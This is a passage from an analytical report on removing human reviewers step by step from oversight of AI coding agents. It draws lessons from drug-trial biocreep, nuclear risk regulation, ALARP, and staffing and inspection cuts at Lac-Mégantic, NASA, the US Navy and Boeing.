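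Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from one trial to the next. Under most assumptions, fewer than 1% of the series led to approval of an ineffective drug, and the highest was 6%. Biocreep was more common when a drug's effect could change between trials. In one version, the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45%. Up to 16.3% of those series led to approval of an ineffective drug, and up to 4.9% led to approval of a harmful one. Larger trials reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

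In one variation especially relevant to staffing cuts, new drugs tended to be slightly worse than whichever drug was then the standard, and the share of patients who could benefit also fell. An ineffective drug got through in 23% of these series, compared with none when the new drugs' average quality stayed fixed. Removing checkers one by one looks more like the first case, because each proposal starts from the current chain and usually takes something away.

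Everson-Stewart and Emerson chose how good the simulated drugs were, so their simulations show which assumptions matter but not how often biocreep happens in real medicine. A company that adds up the results of old trials assumes its checkers still work as well as they did then. That may be false if the coding agent now makes different mistakes or the remaining engineer has twice as much to read.

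The starting estimate also matters. Among the series that the researchers examined in detail, those that ended with the approval of an ineffective drug tended to begin with a higher estimate of the first drug's effect. Likewise, a company that overestimates the protection its original chain provides will think it can safely remove more of it than it can.

*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the older drug's original placebo trials. Similarly, the payments company could compare each proposed chain with the original one as well as with last month's.

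### Checkers that cover for each other

Even comparing with the original chain can mislead a company that assesses each checker separately. Suppose checkers A and B catch the same 90 of 100 flaws, and nobody else catches any of those 90. Each checker's marginal catch is zero because the other catches the same flaws. The company could remove either one without letting more flaws escape, but removing both would let 90 more through.

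If two managers each test the removal of one checker, A or B, against the original chain, both will correctly report that their checker adds nothing. Approving both removals on that evidence would be a mistake. If the company removes A and then measures B again, B's marginal catch will have risen from zero to 90%.

The loss from removing two checkers has three parts:

Added escapes = flaws only A catches + flaws only B catches + flaws that both catch but nobody else does

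Flaws that either checker could catch don't count toward either one's marginal catch. In the payments company's chain, the AI reviewer missed 30 of 100 flaws, the first engineer stopped 18 of those, and the second stopped four more. If the second engineer could also have caught 15 of the first engineer's 18, the first engineer's marginal catch is 3% and the second's is 4%. Removing both engineers would let 22 more flaws escape, raising the total from eight to 30, but adding their marginal catches predicts only seven more.

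This can happen even when checkers share no blind spots. If three independent checkers each miss 10% of flaws, together they miss 0.1%, and each has a marginal catch of 0.9%. Removing two of them raises the miss rate by 9.9 percentage points, not the 1.8 you get by adding their marginal catches, because the remaining checker misses 10% of flaws.

Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) describes the same dependence when companies add safeguards. An expensive safeguard may be worth buying on its own, but not once a cheaper one is in place. By the same logic, the expensive one becomes more valuable if the company later removes the cheaper one.

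Measuring each checker afresh against the current chain solves this problem, provided that two departments don't each remove a checker at the same time. It doesn't solve multiplying margins, because it leaves out the losses from earlier removals. The company therefore needs to compare against the current chain to measure what a checker adds now, and against the original chain to measure the total loss.

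### When nothing goes wrong

After removing a checker, people often treat a year without trouble as evidence that the next removal will be safe. Amazon's Eric Brandwine used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for something similar among people who approve agents' actions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986.

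Engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no such damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, so engineers and managers gradually accepted more of it. A second seal behind the first also reassured them. In Vaughan's account, they analysed the damage and followed the official approval process, and each safe flight made the next decision look more reasonable.

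Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why such changes tend to go in one direction. Managers constantly seek lower costs and workers seek less effort, but the limit of safe operation is often invisible until someone crosses it, so an organisation tends to drift towards that limit. Backup checks hide the limit further, because someone who skips one check sees no harm as long as the others still work.

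A year without a serious incident is weak evidence that removing a checker was safe. Suppose the original chain has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year, and the company removes one checker a year, doubling the risk each time. The risk rises to 2%, 4%, 8% and then 16%. The chance that all four years pass without a serious incident is still about 73% (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84). Managers would probably feel more confident after four such years, even though the yearly risk had risen sixteenfold.

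Both theories can be criticized for explaining accidents only in hindsight. If 100 companies each make five small cuts and three of the companies later have a disaster, investigators will find five small cuts at each of those three. They could easily conclude that the cuts caused the disasters, although the other 97 companies also made five cuts. Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by reconstructing what the engineers knew at the time, but she still chose the case because of the accident.

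Drift is also hard to distinguish from learning while it is happening. Airlines went from three people in the cockpit to two, and years of safe two-pilot flights made regulators more comfortable with the change. If those aircraft had started crashing, the same history might now be a standard example of drift. The payments company can't use either theory to predict which removal will make the system unsafe. The theories are more useful as a reason not to treat years without an incident as strong evidence of safety.

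### Increases too small for each test

A company that tests every removal may still miss the increase. In the trial described earlier, flaws escaped the full chain in 0.8% of changes. Suppose four removals each add 0.2 percentage points, taking the rate to 1.6%, and the company compares 3,000 changes before each removal with 3,000 after it. On average, each comparison would show only six more changes with escaped flaws, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

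Each comparison has about a 9% to 13% chance of finding a significant increase, so all four removals pass about 63% of the time. A single comparison of the original chain with the final one, using the same number of changes, has about an 80% chance of detecting the total increase. The company would need about 35,000 changes in each group to have the same chance of detecting the increase from the first removal alone.

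A non-inferiority test gives better protection because unclear evidence counts against the removal. With a margin of half a percentage point and 3,000 changes in each group, the first removal would pass only about 23% of the time. But this protection depends on a measurement that can distinguish a good chain from a bad one.

*Through the looking glass* calls this ability assay sensitivity. A trial without it will usually fail to show that one treatment is better than another, but it can easily appear to show that one is no worse. For example, if the model that marks the payments company's trial misses the same errors as the AI reviewer, a larger trial would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

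Mixing the two groups also makes them look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a new treatment can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. A second engineer who still glances at changes meant for the shorter chain could have a similar effect.

European drug regulators suggest including a placebo group where possible, to check that a trial can detect a useless treatment. Giving patients a placebo is often unethical, but the payments company can safely put planted flaws through a deliberately weak chain, as long as it removes them before release. If the weak chain scores as well as the full one, the flaws are too easy to catch or the marking is unreliable, and the trial can't justify removing a checker.

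### The case for small steps

A company can remove several checkers and still end up safer than it began. If each removal raises escapes by 20%, but improvements to the AI reviewer then cut them by 25%, escapes fall by about a third over four rounds. A company that considered only the four removals would wrongly conclude that its risk had grown.

Some of the simulated drug trials had a similar result. When new drugs varied widely in quality, the approved drugs tended to get better over time, because some of the new ones were much better than the first drug. In the series that Everson-Stewart and Emerson plotted, the standard drug's effect moved up and down instead of declining steadily.

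However, removing checkers still sacrifices some safety, even when the AI reviewer improves. If the payments company had kept all its checkers while the reviewer improved, escapes would have fallen by 68%. The company gave up part of that reduction to lower its costs. That can be a good trade, but the company should make it knowingly.

Small steps also give a company the chance to stop. In the example, removing both engineers at once would raise escapes from eight to 30, while removing only the second would raise them to 12. If the company then measured the first engineer's marginal catch again, it would find that this engineer had become much more important. A single large cut would also make it harder to tell which engineer would have caught the failures that followed, and might leave nobody who could resume the work.

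The removals must be far enough apart for problems from one to appear before the next. If a serious flaw usually takes six months to surface and the company removes a checker every three months, it may have removed two more checkers before the first removal causes visible trouble.

A cautious company that wants to take a small step should usually stop sending the second engineer 5% of changes, rather than cut the time the engineer spends on every change by 5%. This limits the possible harm, and the company can still measure the full effect of removing the check on the affected changes. Cutting the time spent on every change spreads a tiny difference across all of them, which makes it very hard to detect.

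### How the US nuclear regulator tracks the total

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had guidance on this kind of problem since 1998. Nuclear plant owners sometimes ask to relax a requirement, such as how often they must test a valve. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how an owner can justify such a request. The owner uses a model of the plant's possible accidents to estimate how much the change would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

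| Added chance of core damage per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

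The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter, and a request has to satisfy both sets. The NRC treats the boundaries as approximate. A plant that meets them must also keep adequate safety margins and several layers of defence, and its owner must monitor the results.

On their own, these limits would not prevent a long series of small increases. Suppose a plant starts with a core damage risk of 5 in 100,000, and each change adds 0.9 in 1,000,000. Every change falls in the top row of the table, but 55 of them would almost double the plant's risk while still leaving it just below 1 in 10,000.

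The guide's main protection against this is its rule on cumulative change. Owners should assess each request in light of earlier ones, and the accident model should ideally include the effects of past changes. For approved or pending changes that the model doesn't yet include, owners should submit the estimated increase in risk, the parts of the plant affected, any compensating measures, and the monitoring results.

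An up-to-date model can also show when two safeguards back each other up, because it calculates the effect of removing the second from a plant that has already lost the first. But the NRC acknowledges that combined effects are sometimes hard to model. This is one reason it insists on layers of defence even when the calculated risk is low. These layers protect against failures that nobody thought to include in the model.

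Owners may also combine several changes in one request, so that reductions in risk offset increases. But the NRC says they shouldn't offset a higher risk of a fairly likely accident with a lower risk of a very unlikely one, such as one caused by an earthquake. By the same reasoning, the payments company shouldn't excuse more double charges by pointing to better protection against a data-centre fire.

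The NRC says it could have designed a more lenient system, which might have let owners drop any measure that wasn't needed for adequate protection and didn't justify its cost. Instead it allowed only small increases in risk, because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI agents, which have a much shorter record than nuclear reactors. But few software companies have anything like a nuclear plant's accident model, so they would have to rely more on planted flaws and direct comparison.

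### Reverse ALARP

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that this means adopting a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

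In a reverse ALARP argument, a company uses this test to justify removing a safeguard, claiming that removal would save far more money than the safeguard's protection is worth. Oil & Gas UK, an industry body, gives the example of an ageing site where a safety device has stopped working. The owner might argue that the site will close soon, so repairing the device isn't worth the cost. Oil & Gas UK rejects this argument, reasoning that the device was installed in the first place, which shows that having it is good practice. It makes an exception if the reason for the device has changed, for example because the hazard no longer exists.

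HSE took a similar position in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular for its inspectors that it has since withdrawn. It said that relaxing a safeguard would be exceptional, for instance when a substance turned out to be far less toxic than people had thought, or when far fewer people were at risk. It also said that the law did not allow choosing a less safe option merely because it was much cheaper.

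This blocks one way that safety can gradually decline. Each removal brings a certain saving and a small, uncertain increase in risk, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can favour one removal after another. If the second engineer costs the payments company $25,000 a year and prevents $10,000 of expected harm, that comparison favours removal. Under the circular, this difference would not have justified removal near the limit of tolerable risk, where a company could refuse a safeguard only if it cost at least ten times its benefit. For risks that were already low, the engineer's ratio of 2.5 might have been enough.

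HSE lets companies replace accepted good practice with something else if they can show it controls the risk at least as well. It also lets a company that chose to exceed the required standard return to it. So the case for removing the second engineer would depend partly on whether having two human reviewers is accepted good practice or an extra precaution. Software companies have no consensus on this, since some organisations require human review of every change and StrongDM forbids it.

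A good objection to Oil & Gas UK's reasoning is that a safeguard's existence doesn't prove it was good practice, since a company may have installed it by mistake or without testing it. Applied strictly, the rule could protect even a sign-off that had caught nothing in a fair test.

The wider test is also being questioned. A UK taskforce recommended asking whether a measure is proportionate, instead of whether its cost is grossly disproportionate, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. HSE has also been reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors. These duties concern people's health and safety, so they wouldn't cover most payment errors, but the company can still use the principle that a saving alone doesn't show that a safeguard has become unnecessary.

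### Setting a risk budget

A risk budget limits the total risk that all removals can add, measured against the original chain. Each removal uses up part of the budget, and later removals must fit within what is left.

Suppose six of every 100 flaws escaped the payments company's original chain, and the company set a budget of three more. For the table, suppose also that the company measured each checker's marginal catch just before the proposed removal.

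| Checker removed | Escapes per 100 flaws, before and after | Added by this removal | Total added | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 6 to 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third engineer | 7 to 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second engineer (proposed) | 8 to 12 | 4 | 6 | 3 over |

The first two removals stay within the budget. The third would exceed it and leave the company with twice as many escapes as the original chain. If the company compared the result only with last month's chain, it would see a 50% increase.

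The budget works only if the starting point stays fixed. If a company resets it each January, the budget becomes an annual allowance, and the increases can multiply just as they do with the 20% margins. Keeping the original starting point is difficult because the tester may have left and the coding agent may now make different mistakes. Before the first removal, the company should save a set of flaws and a record of who caught which ones. These old results won't show how the original chain would handle new kinds of flaws, so the estimate of the total will become less certain over time.

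Serious flaws need a separate budget, or a company could offset a rise in double charges with a fall in misplaced buttons. The company also has to decide in advance which improvements can restore the budget. It seems reasonable to count a new check that catches the same flaws as the person it replaces. If every general improvement in AI counted, the company could use all the gains to remove people, and customers would never see fewer failures.

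The added risk also depends on how many changes the agent makes. Removing the second engineer adds four escapes a year if the agent produces 100 flaws, but 12 if it produces 300. A company whose code output grows as fast as Meta's could exceed a yearly limit on escapes without removing anyone else, so it should recalculate how many escapes past removals add as its agents do more work.

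## Staffing and inspection cuts made step by step

Railways, the US Navy and NASA reduced crews or inspections in stages. Some of these cuts came before a disaster, and others caused no measured harm. After a disaster, investigators often couldn't establish whether the people who had been cut would have prevented it.

### One-person oil trains in Quebec

Late on 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and left for the night. The train's 72 tank cars held 7.7 million litres of crude oil, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2014) reports that firefighters then put out a fire in the locomotive and switched off its engine, after which air leaked out of the brakes that were providing most of the force holding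 the train. The train rolled about seven miles downhill and derailed at 65 miles per hour in the centre of Lac-Mégantic. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The railway, Montreal, Maine & Atlantic (MMA), had removed the second crew member in stages. The table follows the account in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*.

| Date | What the railway did | What the regulator, Transport Canada, did |
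|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Proposed one-person trains on the 23 miles between the US border and Lac-Mégantic, as a test | Raised concerns about fatigue, rule-breaking and poor maintenance |
| May 2010 | Started the test, with crews going as far as Nantes and sometimes further | Repeated its doubts about the railway's suitability |
| December 2011 | Announced an extension west to Farnham | Asked for a new risk assessment |
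| July 2012 | Started one-person trains between Lac-Mégantic and Farnham | Found out in late August, and did not check that the promised safety measures were in place |

MMA argued that people pay more attention when they work alone, and also pointed to its one-person trains in the United States. The claim about attention resembles Sagan's point about social shirking, and it may be true of some tasks. But the test on the 23 miles couldn't confirm it, because nobody had chosen performance indicators or set up formal monitoring, so the test could fail only if something went visibly wrong.

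In a two-person crew, the conductor decided how many hand brakes the parked train needed and applied them, and both people were responsible for securing it. A lone engineer had to do all of this. MMA's second risk assessment listed 16 risks but did not cover how one person would secure a train and leave it unattended.

After the accident, investigators surveyed MMA's crews about how they parked trains at Nantes. Two-person crews consistently applied at least the minimum number of hand brakes, while some lone engineers said they applied fewer. Shortly before the accident, another lone engineer had parked an MMA train about ten miles away with five hand brakes on, although the company's minimum for a train of that length was 11.

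Despite this evidence, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2014) could not conclude whether running the train with one person had contributed to the accident. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Loose Ends and Unanswered Questions* criticises the board for leaving one-person operation off its list of causes even though the body of its report contained evidence against the practice.

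The board's caution is reasonable as a judgement about one night, because MMA's crews were generally poor at this task. From 2009 to 2012, employees failed 7 of 66 supervisors' tests on the hand-brake rules (11%), compared with 3.4% of all tests. Supervisors seldom checked whether crews had tested the brakes by trying to move the train. A conductor might have applied enough brakes, or might have made the same mistake as the engineer. Still, the survey suggests that a second person made it more likely that the train would have at least the minimum number of hand brakes. The board's finding leaves the question open, so it doesn't show that the conductor was unnecessary.

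### One-person trains elsewhere

Another Canadian railway, the Quebec North Shore and Labrador, made the same cut with much better results on its second attempt. The railway, which mainly serves iron-ore mines, began running one-person freight trains in 1996, and on the second day one of them hit the back of a stationary train. Investigators counted the one-person crew as a contributing factor because the railway had not analysed the change thoroughly or introduced effective safeguards.

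The railway tried again in 1997 under 69 conditions it had worked out with the regulator, its employees and others. Engineers received 120 to 130 hours of training and closer supervision, and devices on the locomotives detected nearby trains. By 2003, Transport Canada was recommending this arrangement to MMA as a model. MMA thought the 69 conditions unattainable and dropped the idea for several years. In 2008, a rule change allowed railways to run one-person trains without asking for exemptions.

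Both railways ended up with one person in the cab, so their different safeguards may explain part of the difference in results. We can't confidently attribute all of it to safeguards, because the iron-ore railway runs on a closed system through mostly rural country. Railways in the United States, Europe, Australia and New Zealand also run one-person trains, often with technology that makes up for some of what the second person did.

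Canada's National Research Council similarly concluded, in a study for the regulator, that cutting a crew to one person reduces safety unless the railway also changes how it operates and adds technology. It recommended a two-year pilot with detailed monitoring. Transport Canada had wanted the study by October 2009, but it came out in March 2012, four months before MMA extended its one-person trains to Farnham.

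US regulators have also had to decide without good statistics. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring two people on most trains, though it admitted having no reliable data on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019. In 2024 it adopted a two-person rule with exceptions, including some for small railways that already ran trains with one person. Under that rule, a railway that wants a smaller crew generally has to justify it, which MMA never had to do.

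### Fewer inspections on the Space Shuttle

Contractor inspectors checked many of the technicians' tasks on the Space Shuttle, and government inspectors checked some of them again. NASA cut both layers of inspection over more than a decade. The figures come from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003), an appendix to the inquiry into the shuttle's loss. Kennedy Space Center prepared the shuttles for launch, and Marshall Space Flight Center managed the engines, boosters and external fuel tank.

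| Inspections | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, government | 44,000 (1989) | about 8,500 (2003) | 81% |
| Kennedy, contractor | 300,000 (1989) | about 140,000 (2003) | 53% |
| Marshall, government | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 (2002) | 72% |
| Marshall, contractor | 821,000 (1990) | 461,000 (2002) | 44% |

NASA made the cuts for financial and technical reasons. It reduced the Shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, as the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported, and treated the Shuttle as a mature system that a contractor could run with less supervision. Engineers reviewed the most critical tasks and work that nobody could see later, and kept government inspections for these.

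That was a sensible way to cut one layer. But by 2003, a contractor's inspector had also checked every task that a government inspector checked at Kennedy. If the same was true in 1989, tasks with two inspections fell from 44,000 to 8,500, while tasks with at least one fell from 300,000 to 140,000. Some tasks may have lost both inspections. An engineer who judged the government's cut separately could have relied on a contractor's inspection that was about to be cut too.

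NASA couldn't tell from its records how much the remaining inspectors were catching. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that Kennedy's inspectors had formally rejected work in 20 of 141,127 inspections over two and a half years, or about one in 7,000. The board considered this rate statistically improbable. Managers had discouraged inspectors from rejecting work and told them to help the contractor fix it instead, and nobody recorded the faults fixed this way.

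Two findings suggested that faults were getting past inspectors. Workers found parts stamped "ground test only" on shuttles, in some cases after the parts had flown. After a short circuit during a 1999 launch, NASA inspected Columbia's wiring far more thoroughly than usual and recorded 4,884 anomalies. Routine checks had missed these, but the cancelled inspections might also have missed them, because this was a new kind of inspection.

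Columbia broke up in February 2003 because foam from the external tank had struck its wing during launch. The board called the weaknesses in quality assurance "unrelated to the Columbia accident" but warned that they could contribute to a future one. The inspection cuts are therefore one of the cases where nobody has shown that cuts caused a disaster. This is only modestly reassuring, because NASA flew just 88 missions from the loss of Challenger in 1986 through Columbia's last flight. Even if all 88 had taken place after the full cuts, the absence of losses from missed inspections would be compatible with a risk of about one in 29 per mission.

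The board also found that Kennedy's list of required inspections left out many critical items and included some unnecessary ones, so restoring all the old inspections would have been a poor remedy. Kennedy needed a way to change the list as it learned more, but barely had one. For two years, staff had asked to add a final check of the main engines, and managers repeatedly refused because they had too few inspectors. Some also believed the existing list rested on sound engineering and shouldn't need changing.

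After the accident, NASA let anyone propose a change to Kennedy's inspection list. Each decision came with a written reason and could be appealed. NASA also began a review of the whole list, increased random inspections and added inspection points for the external tank.

### Smaller crews on US warships

From 2003 to 2012, the US Navy reduced the crews of many surface ships to save money, under a programme called optimal manning. *Military Personnel* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimated that a planned destroyer with about 70% fewer sailors than the previous class could save $18 billion over the life of 32 ships.

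The designers of that destroyer planned for a small crew from the start, much as aircraft makers simplified cockpits before removing the flight engineer. On ships already in service, the Navy removed sailors without adequately dealing with their work, according to Navy Times' *Overworked Navy ships still don't have enough sailors* (2017).

GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that rising maintenance costs offset the savings on personnel, and that maintenance backlogs grew. GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) put the extra maintenance at tens of millions of dollars and said the experiment had backfired. However, costs and backlogs kept rising for most types of ship after the programme ended and the Navy had partly restored the crews. This may be because neglected maintenance takes years to catch up on, or because something besides crew size was also raising the costs.

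In 2017, separate collisions involving the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain killed 17 sailors. Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021) describes the gaps that investigators found in both crews. The Fitzgerald had for some time lacked vital quartermasters, who help to navigate. Some of the people steering the McCain had come from other ships and had no training on its controls.

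GAO later reported that the Navy had concluded that overwork, fatigue and poor training contributed to the collisions. This is much stronger evidence about the role of the crews' condition than the Canadian investigators had about the role of the missing conductor at Lac-Mégantic. The link to the 2003 cuts is weaker, because optimal manning had ended five years before the collisions, and restoring the old number of sailors wouldn't have helped the McCain if none of them had learned to use its steering system. The cuts probably made overwork more likely, but they were only one of several causes.

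### Boeing's plan to remove inspections

In 2019, The Seattle Times reported that Boeing planned to cut up to 900 quality inspectors over two years. The company said new tools and better production methods would make many second checks unnecessary, and mechanics would sign off more of their own work. The inspectors' union objected that this removed an independent check.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Workers at Boeing had taken the panel off to repair the aircraft and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the work, so no inspector was asked to check it. Boeing then announced extra inspections at its own factories and at its fuselage supplier. It also said its commercial aircraft business had 20% more inspectors than in 2019.

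The accident doesn't tell us whether the 2019 plan was dangerous, because even more inspectors couldn't have checked work that nobody had reported. Sending people only the code changes that an AI model labels as risky has the same weakness, since they won't see risky changes that the model fails to label.

### Whether anyone tracked the total

NASA knew how many inspections it had cancelled, but not how many faults they would have caught. A manager had made this harder to estimate by replacing a Kennedy Space Center system that sent each reported fault and its remedy back to the person who had found the fault. The replacement, a contractor's database, set no deadline for a reply. NASA needed a record of what inspectors caught to estimate the risk of the cuts.

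The Navy's difficulty was that smaller crews cut personnel costs straight away but raised maintenance costs later, in a different account. GAO saw the full effect by combining the two. It had begun questioning the programme well before the collisions. Its *Military Readiness* (2010) urged the Navy to reassess its assumptions about crew sizes and how it measured the results. By 2021, GAO was complaining that the Navy was masking how short of sailors its ships were.

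Transport Canada had several chances to look at the whole change at MMA, but it had no clear role in doing so. In February 2012 it told the railway that it did not approve one-person operation, and that MMA only had to comply with the existing rules. Its regional office remained worried but had no decision to make. In March 2013, after the one-person trains were already running, Transport Canada published guidance for its staff on judging these proposals.

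A risk budget like the one described earlier would have helped each organisation only if someone had measured the effect of the cuts and had the authority to refuse further ones. Transport Canada had many doubts but little power to act on them. NASA's managers could have acted, but they had poor information.

### Whether the compensating measures lasted

Organisations usually promise a safeguard to offset a cut, such as better training or random checks. MMA planned about four hours of training for its lone engineers. Several of them, including the engineer in the accident, instead got a short briefing in a manager's office, some within an hour of their first solo departure. The briefing covered short naps and a rule to call the traffic controller at least every 30 minutes, which crews didn't consistently follow. It didn't cover the tasks the conductor used to do.

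MMA did better with the equipment. It fitted mirrors to its locomotives, extended its radio coverage and gave crews remote controls. A fitted mirror stays in place even on a busy night, whereas a promised half-hourly call depends on someone making it each time. But none of this equipment helped to hold a parked train.

Informal promises can lapse quickly after a check is made optional, as one small software case shows. A client team at Atomic Object, a software consultancy, made human code review optional, so that a change needed only an AI tool's approval. The team agreed to keep sharing its pull requests, to ask a person to review the riskier ones, and to put more effort into automated tests. *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, written by one of the team's developers, reports that within a few weeks people had stopped sharing their changes and requesting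 reviewers, even for the risky ones. The extra work on tests never became a priority.

The developer blames pressure to deliver, which leaves little time for anything optional. The AI approval survived, presumably because nobody could merge a change without it. The payments company should likewise build its compensating measures into the process. If changes to refund rules still need a person's approval, the system should block any change that lacks it.

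The Atomic Object account comes from one developer and contains no count of missed flaws, so it can't show that the software got worse, and the developer doesn't claim that it did. On a later, smaller team that worked in one room, optional review caused fewer problems because people could see what their colleagues were doing.

An inspection staff can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. After an independent team criticised the shortage of inspectors at Kennedy in 1999, NASA added about 35. By 2003, retirements and promotions had removed most of that increase, and budget limits had delayed the replacements.

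Duane Deal, an Air Force general on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, wrote in a supplement to its *Report Volume II* (2003) that Kennedy's quality manager discouraged unscheduled inspections. According to testimony, the manager threatened inspectors who carried them out, even after one inspector had found a "ground test only" part on a shuttle. These inspectors' job description included checking the contractor's work independently, so an organisation chart would have shown a safeguard that hardly existed.

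Marshall took a better approach by moving each compulsory inspection it cancelled to a list of optional ones. The contractor, Thiokol, would phone Marshall's inspectors 15 minutes before a task on that list but would not wait for them. This avoided most of the delay and let inspectors return to a task if they saw a worrying trend. But it relied on someone being free at short notice, and Marshall was about ten people short. The payments company could copy the arrangement by notifying the second engineer of every release and letting it proceed unless the engineer objects in time. It should also count how many notices the engineer opens.

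### Whether the people removed did unlisted work

Managers tend to plan staffing cuts around a job's official duties. In 2012, researchers for the US railway regulator studied the work of freight conductors and found that they help the engineer watch the line, plan ahead and solve problems. Their work gets harder in mountain country and when something unexpected happens. The researchers concluded that positive train control, a system that can stop a train automatically, would not replace all of this support. MMA never analysed these tasks with the employees who would have to take them over.

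The Navy based crew sizes on the workload at sea and did not measure the work in port, because it assumed that ships were always busier at sea. All 12 crews that GAO interviewed reported being overworked in port. Many sailors were away on training, on leave or filling gaps on other ships, and those who stayed also had to stand guard and do other duties.

At Kennedy, some of the unlisted work was inspection. When managers refused to make the final engine check official, inspectors kept doing it informally. If those inspectors had left, someone counting official inspections would not have noticed the loss.

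The Atomic Object developer thought the AI tools were good at catching bugs, and decent at checking business requirements when the descriptions were clear. But the team also lost things that a catch rate would not measure. They missed having a colleague point out a simpler design or mention that someone had already solved the problem elsewhere. They also lost track of each other's work, which made it harder to offer help.

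### How choosing disasters distorts the lesson

We know how MMA's crews parked their trains because one train destroyed the centre of a town. If it had stayed on the slope, nobody would have surveyed the crews, and MMA might be cited as a railway that saved money without causing harm. We therefore can't use cases chosen this way to estimate how often step-by-step cuts end badly. Theories of drift have the same hindsight problem. Such cases also leave out accidents at organisations that hadn't cut anything.

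The Shuttle inquiry shows how easily investigators can find cuts that played no part in an accident. An equally thorough inquiry at an organisation with a clean record might find just as many cuts.

GAO's criticism of the Navy is less open to this objection because it began years before anyone died. But Congress tends to ask for audits of programmes that already worry it, so the audited programmes aren't a random sample either. Cuts that go well also produce few reports. Thousands of uneventful journeys by trains with one-person crews get less attention than one derailment, though a company deciding on its own staffing needs to know about both.

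Comparisons within one organisation are more useful because they don't depend on whether a disaster happened. The survey at Nantes compared one-person and two-person crews doing the same task on the same railway, but investigators carried it out after 47 people had died, when crews had good reason to be careful about what they admitted. MMA could have made the comparison itself in 2010 by having a supervisor count the hand brakes set on parked trains. The company might then have seen the difference before it extended one-person trains to Farnham.

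## A procedure for deciding on each removal

The parts of a workable procedure already exist in separate fields. Chemical plants have a method for judging whether a shift can still cope after a staffing cut, and a researcher in software security has proposed rules for which actions an AI agent may take alone. Medicine and nuclear regulation supply the test for accepting a removal and the running total across removals. That these parts can be combined into one procedure for AI oversight chains is an inference, and nobody has tested the combined procedure.

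### A staffing test from the chemical industry

Around 2000, the UK's Health and Safety Executive noticed that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams and worried that the smaller shifts might not cope in an emergency. It commissioned the consultancy Entec to develop a method for checking whether they could, which Brabazon and Conlin (2001) describe in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*.

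A team starts with a dangerous scenario, such as a gas leak on a weekday. It then works through eight decision trees of yes/no questions to test whether the people on shift could notice the problem, diagnose it and make the plant safe in time. One tree covers whether someone is always in the control room. If not, the team has to say how long the operator can be away, whether an accident could become unrecoverable in that time, how an alarm would reach the operator, and what happens if the alarm fails. The staffing fails the test if the team has no good answer.

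The team then rates the site on a set of ladders. Each ladder describes practice in one subject, such as training, fatigue or managing change, from poor to excellent. A site can't claim a rung until it fully meets every rung below it. Some managers who tried the method wanted an overall score, but Brabazon and Conlin refused because good results in one area could hide bad results in another.

The method can show that a team is too small, but it doesn't calculate the right size. A site that fails can move tasks to other people or improve its equipment instead of hiring. A site that wants to cut staff first rates its present arrangements, then revises its plan until the plan rates at least as well, and rates itself again within six months of the change. This is stricter than a risk budget, which allows risk to rise somewhat.

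Trials at chemical sites revealed problems that a job description would not show. At one site, a single operator ran the control room and sometimes left it to work outside. A contractor who caused a toxic gas leak might go there to report it and find nobody. The site had told contractors to call security instead, and two of them gave the right answer when asked, but the site still decided to put up a reminder.

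These trials show that people can use the method, not that it prevents accidents. One manager called it very subjective, and others disagreed about where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable practice. The method has still become part of normal regulation. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) reports the regulator's view that companies should use this method or an equally effective one, and that it works fully only if the workforce really takes part.

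### Which actions an agent may take alone

The chemical method assumes that people run the plant, so it can't determine how much an AI agent should do without them. Ghanem proposes deciding this separately for each kind of action, using five criteria: how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone could undo it, whether a person has time to review the action, whether there is a check independent of the agent, and whether an attacker could influence the action. The table adds examples from the payments company.

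| Level | Who acts | When Ghanem allows it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
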